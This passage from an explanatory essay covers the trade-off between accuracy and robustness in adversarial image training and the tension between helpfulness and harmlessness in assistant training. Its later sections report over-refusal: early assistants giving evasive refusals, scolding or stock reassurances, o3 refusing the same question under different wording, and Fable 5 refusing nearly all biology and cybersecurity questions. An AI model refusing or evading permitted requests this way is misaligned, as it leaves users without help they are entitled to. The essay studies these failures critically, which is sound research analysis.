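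For CIFAR-10, the falling curve is decent evidence that finite data causes part of the drop in accuracy. The prediction that the drop will reach zero is an extrapolation from experiments with adversaries at most half as strong as the usual one. The drop that Tsipras and colleagues found with 50,000 images is equally weak evidence about what would happen with 50 million.

### Why robustness takes more examples

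*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. The proof concerns a problem with two classes, whose examples form bell-shaped clouds around two opposite points.

In a version with invented numbers, each example has 10,000 features. In one class, every feature averages either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know. In the other class, all the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern in any single feature.

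A learner can store one example and classify a new one by multiplying the two feature by feature and adding up the products. The total is around 10,000, give or take 2,600, if both examples belong to the same class, and around −10,000 if they belong to different classes. One stored example is therefore enough for almost perfect clean accuracy.

If an adversary can change each feature by 0.5, the classifier is almost always wrong. Because of the noise, the stored features have an average size of about 4, so pushing all 10,000 features in the wrong direction shifts the total by about 20,000. If the learner averages 25 stored examples instead, the noise shrinks to a fifth, and the adversary can shift the total by only about 5,800. That is too little to overcome a total of 10,000, so the classifier is both accurate and robust.

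In the general version, the noise grows with the number of features, d, so that one example is always just enough for clean accuracy. If the adversary can change each feature by ε, robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples. When the number of examples falls short of that by a factor that grows like the logarithm of d, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under attack, because the examples don't contain enough information about the pattern.

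This result is about robust accuracy, so it doesn't explain why a robust network would do worse on unaltered images. It also depends heavily on the distribution. If every feature is +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, as in Nakkiran's example, and one training example is enough for robustness too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to their networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. The same step made no real difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

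### How correct examples can make predictions worse

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, so one might expect it to improve clean accuracy, or at least do no harm. Raghunathan and colleagues showed why it can do harm, using a problem with three features. With numbers filled in, suppose the correct answer for any input is

1 × (first feature) + 0.1 × (second feature) + 1.1 × (third feature).

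The learner has to find these three weights. It sees one example, (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1.1. This fixes the third weight but leaves the other two open, so the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are 0 and 0. (Large networks also have more weights than their data can fix, and their training favors some solutions over others.)

The error on new inputs depends on how much each feature varies. If the first two features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error is

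1 × (1 − 0)² + 10 × (0.1 − 0)² = 1.10.

Suppose an adversary can turn (0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0). The correct answer is still 1.1, just as a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Robust training adds this second example, so the first two weights must now add up to 1.1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.55 and 0.55, and the error becomes

1 × (1 − 0.55)² + 10 × (0.1 − 0.55)² ≈ 2.23.

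The new example moved the first weight closer to the truth but the second further away, and mistakes in the second count ten times as much. If both variances had been 1, the same example would have reduced the error from 1.01 to about 0.41.

The trade-off here is not fundamental, because the true weights give perfect answers with or without the attack. Accuracy is lost only because there is too little data. One more labeled example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero.

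### Learning from images without labels

Labels are expensive, but the learner in this example could also have done better without more of them. It was missing the information that the second feature varies more than the first, and unlabeled inputs are enough to show that.

Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses such unlabeled inputs. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labeled data, then uses it to guess labels for the unlabeled inputs, and finally trains a robust model on everything. In the example, the robust model's first and second weights must still add up to 1.1, but training now also pushes the model to match the ordinary model's answers on the unlabeled inputs. Raising the second weight would change the answers on those inputs most, so training keeps it small and produces weights of 1 and 0.1, which are exactly right.

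The result is perfect only because of the numbers in this example. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the error would fall from 1.21 for the ordinary model to 0.11. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in problems of this kind, robust self-training never has a larger clean error than the ordinary model, and that an attack doesn't increase the self-trained model's error. The proof assumes that the true rule is linear, the labels contain no noise and the supply of unlabeled inputs is unlimited.

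Photographs meet none of these conditions exactly, so the method needs a test on real images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) took its extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The team used a classifier to pick the 50,000 most suitable images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled test images. The 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues compares several training methods with and without these 500,000 images, using the same network and the usual limit of 8 out of 255.

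| Training method | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

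For a fair comparison, the ordinary model must be trained on the same extra images. With those images, the gap in standard accuracy between the ordinary model and the adversarially trained one fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the gap for TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7. Eleven times as many images closed about 40 percent of each gap, while robust accuracy also rose. At least that much of each gap was incidental. The rest could come from a remaining shortage of data, wrong guesses at the labels or something that no amount of data would fix.

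The loss in clean accuracy seemed to disappear against weaker adversaries. With a smaller network and adversarial changes limited to 2 out of 255, robust self-training reached 95.2 percent clean accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for ordinary training. But the ordinary network was trained without the extra images this time, and it might have been more accurate again with them.

Carmon and colleagues also tested how much the missing labels matter. On SVHN, they trained a robust network on 73,000 labeled images and then added 531,000 more without labels. Robust accuracy rose from 75.3 to 86.0 percent, and clean accuracy from 94.7 to 97.1. Using the true labels of the added images raised robust accuracy only to 86.4 percent, so most of the gain evidently came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10 the returns diminished, and the first 100,000 unlabeled images gave about half the benefit of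 all 500,000.

### When the data needed is out of reach

In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of features, so a large project might be able to collect enough. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially.

Each input in their problem has many large features, all +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. The large features also determine the label, through a table that assigns an arbitrary label to each combination, much like the labels on Li and colleagues' grid. Learning an accurate classifier is trivial, because the sign of the tiny feature gives the label. A perfect robust classifier also exists. It rounds the large features and looks up the label in the table.

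A robust classifier, however, has to see nearly all of the table to learn it, because the adversary can set the tiny feature to zero and knowing the answer for one combination doesn't help predict any other. Suppose a developer has a million examples with 26 large features each. Those features have about 67 million combinations, so the examples cover at most 1.5 percent of the table. The classifier can only guess the rest, and its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is below 51 percent. Each additional large feature doubles the table.

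Unlabeled data would not solve this problem. The tiny feature already shows the label of every unaltered input, so the developer lacks examples rather than labels, and with 100 large features no one could ever collect enough examples. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is incidental in principle, because a classifier with both exists and the developer could find it with enough data, but in practice it is as impossible to remove as a fundamental one.

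Real labels are not arbitrary, so Prach and Lampert also looked for signs of the same difficulty in real images. They used networks whose robustness they could prove, and limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each color value. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points, while longer training on the same images helped much less. At that pace, going from 62 to 92 percent would take 64 times as many images, or about 3 million. It would probably take more, since the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

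CIFAR-10 also seems to have its own version of the tiny feature. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in which the images vary, from the most variation to the least, and removed the top 512, which left only 2 percent of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85 percent of test images correctly, but a robust network classified only 9 percent correctly, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Restoring the 16 strongest directions raised the robust network's accuracy only to 35 percent, although those directions contain 72 percent of the variation.

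These results fit Tsipras and colleagues' explanation, that accurate networks rely on fragile patterns, as well as they fit Prach and Lampert's. The two explanations differ over whether the strong patterns would be enough for high accuracy with unlimited data, and we can't tell from training on 50,000 images. At that size, the loss of clean accuracy is large. Prach and Lampert got either 93.2 percent clean accuracy with no certified robustness, or 76.8 percent clean accuracy with 61.7 percent certified robustness, from the same network design by changing only the training objective. Doubling the data steadily improved robust accuracy, but that doesn't tell us how fast this 16-point loss of clean accuracy would shrink.

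With enough data, even Yang and colleagues' method of choosing the class with the nearest example would work on new images, because almost every new image would have a very close neighbor in the collection. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbor shrinks as CIFAR-10 grows, and estimated that the method would need at least 10³¹ images. Neural networks make much better use of each image, so they may need far fewer. But until someone finds a method that needs only the images available, a developer has to treat the remaining loss of accuracy as fixed, even if a shortage of data is its only cause.

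## Adding computing power and questioning the test: the ceiling on robustness

Robust classifiers may also fall short because nobody has trained a large enough network for long enough. Adversarial training takes more computing than ordinary training because each step begins with a search for the most damaging alteration. With the methods behind the leading CIFAR-10 models, a step takes about nine times as much. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much extra computing would improve robustness, then asked whether a perfect score on the test is possible.

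### Predicting robustness from size, data and quality

They trained more than 200 networks, each with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by image generators to resemble CIFAR-10. The images also varied in quality, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and would be zero for a perfect imitation.

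Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. For images of perfect quality it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is a measure of error that combines performance on unaltered and altered images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but slowly. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large. The 0.48 remains however large both become, and imperfect images raise it, to 0.56 for one of the best generators.

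In the experiments, robust accuracy fell almost linearly as the loss rose, so the researchers could convert one into the other. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent, the predicted ceiling. With perfect images and computing divided well between model size and data, the formula gives about 78 percent for 10²¹ arithmetic operations, 86 percent for 10²⁵ and 89 percent for 10³⁰. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced 2024 chips.

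The scaling law also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the computing used to train it. With the same computing, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, did about 1 point better, with 71.6 percent robust and 93.1 percent clean accuracy. The largest run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million images, set a record of 73.7 percent robust accuracy, with 93.7 percent clean accuracy. More computing therefore raised both kinds of accuracy. The record in Bunzel's 2026 comparison was only slightly higher, at 75.3 percent, and was set by MeanSparse, which uses the same network design.

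The 90 percent ceiling is a long extrapolation. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, and 10³⁰ is several hundred million times more. A second formula that also fits the runs with the poorest images levels off at a loss of 0.52, which would put the ceiling near 87 percent. All the runs used one family of networks and one training method, TRADES, so a different approach might have a different ceiling.

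### When the altered image no longer shows the object

Under attack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted these altered images into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. The people averaged about 64 percent correct. If they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5 percent, close to the ceiling in the scaling law.

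The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, named the original class. The other 727 were invalid. In 39 percent of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned, for example, a horse into something that looked like a dog. The rest didn't clearly show anything.

Part of the ceiling is therefore a fault of the test. The test assumes that changing each color value by at most 8 out of 255 never changes what a picture shows, so "dog" counts as a mistake for an altered horse picture even if anyone would now see a dog. A classifier with perfect judgment would lose points on such images, and more computing power would not change that. An altered horse picture can also apparently look like a dog without being close to any dog picture in the collection, so the real distance between classes may be smaller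 than Yang and colleagues measured from their samples.

However, invalid images explain only a small part of the current shortfall. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people to 96.5 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the network's failures were on valid images.

This small study gives only a rough estimate of human performance. The three people misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so perhaps a third of their errors were unrelated to the attack. The 90.5 percent figure assumes they would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often.

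The raters also saw only images that the network got wrong, so removing any of them could only raise its score. Images spoiled by an attack stayed in the test if the network still gave them their original label. A fairer study would mix both kinds of image and show them to outsiders who don't know how the network answered. These weaknesses affect the figure of 727 more than the main finding, since even a few clear cases show that 100 percent is the wrong target.

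### Changing the aim of robust training

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found a similar fault in the usual aim of adversarial training. Suppose a blurry picture has a 90 percent chance of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 70 percent chance. A perfectly accurate model would give these probabilities. But adversarial training pushes the model to give 90 percent for the altered picture too, so it penalizes the correct answer of 70 percent. Pang and colleagues proposed comparing the model's answer for the altered picture with the correct probability for that picture. If robustness is defined this way, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly robust.

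Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real photographs, so the researchers used their analysis to justify a practical substitute that uses squared error in training. They left the usual test of robust accuracy unchanged.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argued that adversarial training pushes decision boundaries too far from the training images in some directions. Their remedy adds "helper" examples, which *HALO* (2025) describes in detail. Each helper example changes an image in the same direction as an attack, but by twice as much. Its label is the class an ordinary network assigns to the attacked image, which is often wrong. The robust network learns to keep its answer when the change to an image is within the adversary's limit, but to switch when the change is larger.

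These are results for ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10 without extra images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| TRADES with squared errors (Pang and colleagues) | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| Helper examples (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli) | 84.9% | 49.1% |

The last row comes from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), so other training details may differ. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.0 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18. The new methods therefore recovered about 2 and 3 of the nearly 12 points lost.

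In a larger experiment with a million generated images, Pang and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 86.0 to 88.6 percent without lowering robust accuracy. But about 2 points of this gain seem to come from giving less weight to the TRADES penalty, so the new definition may have contributed little. They acknowledge that too little data would still cause a trade-off in practice.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that robust training reduces accuracy unnecessarily. They studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual alteration would fool the network. Changing the strength of the attacks on these images during training barely affected the network's robustness, but it did affect clean accuracy. At least some of the accuracy lost by using full-strength attacks therefore brought no gain in robustness.

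### Attacks that stay among natural images

Pictures of real things make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) examined whether attacks stay within that part. In their tests on letters and handwritten characters, ordinary attacks left it, for example by changing background pixels that are the same in every real image. They also built attacks that stay close to natural images, such as ones that remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

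A mistake on one of these natural-looking images is an ordinary mistake, because the image could have appeared in the test set. As Stutz and colleagues added training data, the networks became both more accurate and more resistant to such attacks. Training on natural-looking attacks also improved accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly when there were few training images.

On images of letters in a thousand fonts, adversarial training with ordinary attacks needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. This suggests that more data can make up for the lost accuracy, although the network with ordinary training might also have improved with the extra images.

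Stutz and colleagues also objected that the adversary in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem changes the true label. They have a point, because in the earlier version with 10,000 weak features, a typical altered example is millions of times more likely to come from the opposite class. A classifier that picks that class is making the best possible guess for an unaltered example with the same features.

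Whether this removes the conflict depends on what the classifier is for. If a spammer adds innocent words to an email until it resembles honest mail, the email is still spam. A filter that lets it through has failed, so the theorem describes a real trade-off for that filter. But if a picture of a horse has been changed until it looks like a dog, there may be no reason to require the label "horse".

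### Combining classifiers

A developer can also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. *MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts how confident the classifiers are and then mixes their outputs, without further training. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 95.2 percent clean and 69.7 percent robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was less accurate on clean images, at 93.7 percent, but more robust, at 73.7 percent. The combination relies on an ordinary classifier that was trained on a large collection of other images, which gives it an advantage over networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

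In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) built a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an input. A small version scored 93.9 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.2 percent under attack at the usual limit. The same type of network scored 84.1 and 43.1 percent after standard adversarial training at that limit.

The two scores, which seem to show robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, come from different settings of the network. A defender who doesn't know whether someone has altered an image has to choose one setting, so a fair comparison would report both scores at that setting. Hou and Liu do report that the network copes with mismatched settings. Their main aim was to replace several specialized networks with one, which they did with only 4.6 percent more parameters. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't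 show that the trade-off has been removed.

### Partial successes and changed goals

A partial success puts an upper limit on the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy. Unless a stronger attack breaks its classifier, *MixedNUTS* shows that a model can reach about 70 percent robust accuracy while losing no more than 4.3 points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary model. This result is not evidence for or against the possibility that a later method could eliminate the remaining loss.

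Changing a definition can make a conflict disappear without making any system better. If "robust" meant resisting only natural-looking attacks, it would mean almost the same as "accurate", and an attacker could still fool the classifier by altering the background. Stutz and colleagues avoided this mistake by also measuring ordinary robustness. They found that adding natural-looking attacks to adversarial training could raise clean accuracy while lowering ordinary robustness.

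One safeguard is to keep reporting results on the old test, as Pang and colleagues did. Their definition and the old test agree only if small alterations never change the correct label, and the invalid images suggest that such alterations sometimes do. When the old test is flawed, whoever replaces it should justify the change by what users need protection from, before seeing which models benefit.

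Another useful check is to run the new test on a system that everyone agrees is unsafe. An accurate ordinary network might do well on a test of natural-looking attacks, although ordinary attacks fool it almost every time. Removing Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images would still leave that network with robust accuracy near zero, so their correction keeps the original goal.

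## Changing the labels and the training: helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers train assistants on labels that record which of two answers somebody preferred, and people disagree about that more than about whether a picture shows a horse. If the people who supply these labels favor refusals, the assistant learns to refuse, and its developers may conclude that a harmless assistant has to be unhelpful.

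### How an assistant learns from comparisons

Training usually starts with people comparing two answers to the same message. A reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

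Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 percent. Training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other, with the largest changes where the prediction was most wrong.

The assistant then writes answers to many messages, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step uses the scores but not people's reasons for their judgments, so if short apologies score well, the assistant will produce more of them.

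### Two sets of labels that disagreed

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any writing or reasoning task and picked the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, such as advice on robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful answer, and training then treated the other answer as better. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

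Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. When a user asks for help robbing a bank, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one, so a model trained only on helpfulness will choose wrongly most of the time.

But a reward model scores the answer together with the user's message, so it can give a higher score to help in one conversation and to refusal in another. Models trained on a mixture of the two sets learned both, and larger ones did so more easily, so part of the conflict came from the size of the model. When Bai and colleagues made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 points in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 points in one with 52 billion. They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

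Early versions of the assistants also gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. If replies are judged only on harm, "I can't answer that" is nearly the best possible reply to a harmful message, and an assistant only has to recognize such messages to use it. Being helpful takes many more skills, so the assistants had almost reached the top of the harmlessness scale while they still had much to learn about helpfulness.

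The labeling method made this worse because crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from that answer. The data therefore contained few good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it, and the assistants learned what to avoid without learning what to do instead. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

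### Replacing the harmlessness labels

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, traced the evasive answers to crowdworkers who had rewarded them. The team replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that followed a short list of written principles, but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

In the first of the method's two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then rewrote the answer to explain that getting into the network would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers, and another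 model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with the human helpfulness labels to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning as before.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting assistants in conversation, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The assistants trained on human labels showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional assistants were almost never evasive and were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, so the assistants trained on human labels had not reached the attainable frontier.

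It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from the labels, because other things changed too. The language model supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, about four times as many as people had supplied in the earlier study. Reinforcement learning also started from a model already trained on the rewritten answers.

The scoring had also changed. In the earlier study, crowdworkers chose the more harmless answer. This time the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. This lowered the scores of the human-feedback assistants, which had learned from labels that rewarded evasion.

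Late in training, the assistant trained on both kinds of human label fell on the harmlessness scale, but it became less harmful on a separate measure that rated its answers without comparing them with another model's. The researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. The harmlessness gap between this assistant and the one trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier study. They attributed this mainly to the new instructions for crowdworkers. Some of the conflict measured earlier therefore depended on how crowdworkers were told to judge harmlessness.

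The constitutional assistants still showed some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model that supplied the labels reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. With too much training, the assistant also began to scold users or add stock reassurances that they were valued and cared for.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

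Many developers have trained assistants to decide whether a request is acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach can be brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound more suspicious.

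Their team at OpenAI trained models to choose among three kinds of response. A model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and a safer suggestion. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Here is how this might work for a request that could be innocent or dangerous, with invented scores:

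| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General explanation without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A model that can only comply or refuse has to choose between the first two rows. If it can also use the other two, it can be more helpful without becoming less safe.

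To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to follow the new approach. Both had the same design, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among the safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and ambiguous requests, and by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious ones.

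The scale accounts for some of that last gain. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model that explains its refusals will score higher even if it gives the user nothing they asked for. The two averages may also cover different sets of prompts, because unsafe answers are left out. OpenAI had also loosened its policy on illicit behavior to allow general information that the old policy ruled out, and it is unclear how much this contributed to the gain.

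A test with human reviewers avoids most of these problems because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and compared the models' answers directly, safe or unsafe. The test used 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and three to five people judged each pair of answers.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found this model more helpful | 30% | 53% |

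The remaining comparisons were ties. The new training also reduced the share of answers rated clearly unsafe by a third. Since only the safety training was meant to differ, this is good evidence that refusal training had left the model short of the attainable frontier of helpfulness and safety. Similarly, Plaut's agents could gather information and offer the user choices before acting, but they didn't use that option. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

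The results come from a company testing its own method, and not all of them improved. In the automated test, the new version gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behavior, although Yuan and colleagues thought these failures were probably less severe. Models trained with the method can still withhold information from people with good reasons to ask. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it declined to give the figures and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

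Others have since worked on making refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Tests for over-refusal use harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest combines prompts like "How do I kill a frozen program?" with prompts that a model should refuse. The second group is necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with prompts written by language models. Both tests depend on someone's judgment about which requests are harmless.

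In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a report on the models' abilities and risks), Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Over-refusal is harder to avoid in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that on security-related programming tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses harmless ones more often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, so the classifiers that screen requests still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

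*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of its tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given. If most of those questions were harmless, Fable 5 over-refused at a very high rate. But a company that screens out whole subjects has chosen to accept such refusals, so we can learn little from that rate about how well a model could separate harmless questions from harmful ones.

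### Fifty-four reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict inside the models. Using the comparisons Anthropic collected for its 2022 study, they trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. They did this with six small language models and repeated each kind of training three times, which gave 54 reward models. They then tested these on 17 tasks related to helpfulness and 8 related to harmlessness, in which the model had to score the best answer highest.

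The mixed models averaged 50 percent on the helpfulness tasks, compared with 51 percent for models trained only on helpfulness. They averaged 61 percent on the harmlessness tasks, compared with 71 percent for models trained only on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that the two objectives interfere with each other during training.

But the models trained only on harmlessness are a poor baseline, as the XSTest results show:

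| Labels used in training | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

Models trained only on harmlessness almost always prefer a refusal, and models trained only on helpfulness almost always prefer an answer. Averaged across the two columns, both kinds are right about half the time, while the mixed models are right 75 percent of the time. Most of the eight harmlessness tasks reward refusal, so a model that refuses indiscriminately gets a high average on them. On one set of dangerous requests, however, the mixed models prefer the refusal only 42 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the models trained only on harmlessness.

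The researchers also calculated "retention": of the questions that at least one single-purpose model answered correctly, the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged about 60 percent. This measure has a similar flaw, because a model that always refuses and one that always answers can together get nearly every question right, even though neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

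A fairer comparison uses new examples of the comparisons on which each model was trained. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
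| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In the SmolLM2 family, mixed training lowered the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the largest model's by about 1 point. This fits the earlier finding that larger models handle both sets of labels better. GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, doesn't show this trend, though its largest mixed model gave the least consistent results across runs. The largest model in the study has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest in 2022, so the study is weak evidence about what today's assistants can learn.

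Tanwar and Atanasova next identified the 10 percent of each model's neurons that were most active on its training data. The helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models shared about half of these neurons, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by just over 1 point at most.

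They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-purpose models into the mixed ones. On the harmlessness tasks, activity from the two kinds of single-purpose model tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. The helpfulness tasks showed almost no consistent pattern.

These experiments suggest that small reward models use many of the same neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they don't show that the two objectives have to conflict. One of the models supplying the activity nearly always favors refusal and the other nearly always favors an answer, so it would be surprising if they pushed in the same direction. The same neurons could still help a model favor an answer to one request and a refusal to another, as long as the rest of the network can tell the requests apart.

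The labels are also a problem because the 2022 harmlessness comparisons tended to reward evasion, so the mixed models had to learn to favor evasive answers in some conversations and engaged ones in others. The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of a sample. A better test would be to relabel the same pairs of answers under the later instructions, then train models of several sizes on both sets of labels. If the loss disappeared with the new labels, the old ones would have caused it. If it remained but shrank in larger models, limited model size would be the more likely cause.

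### How much each cause explains

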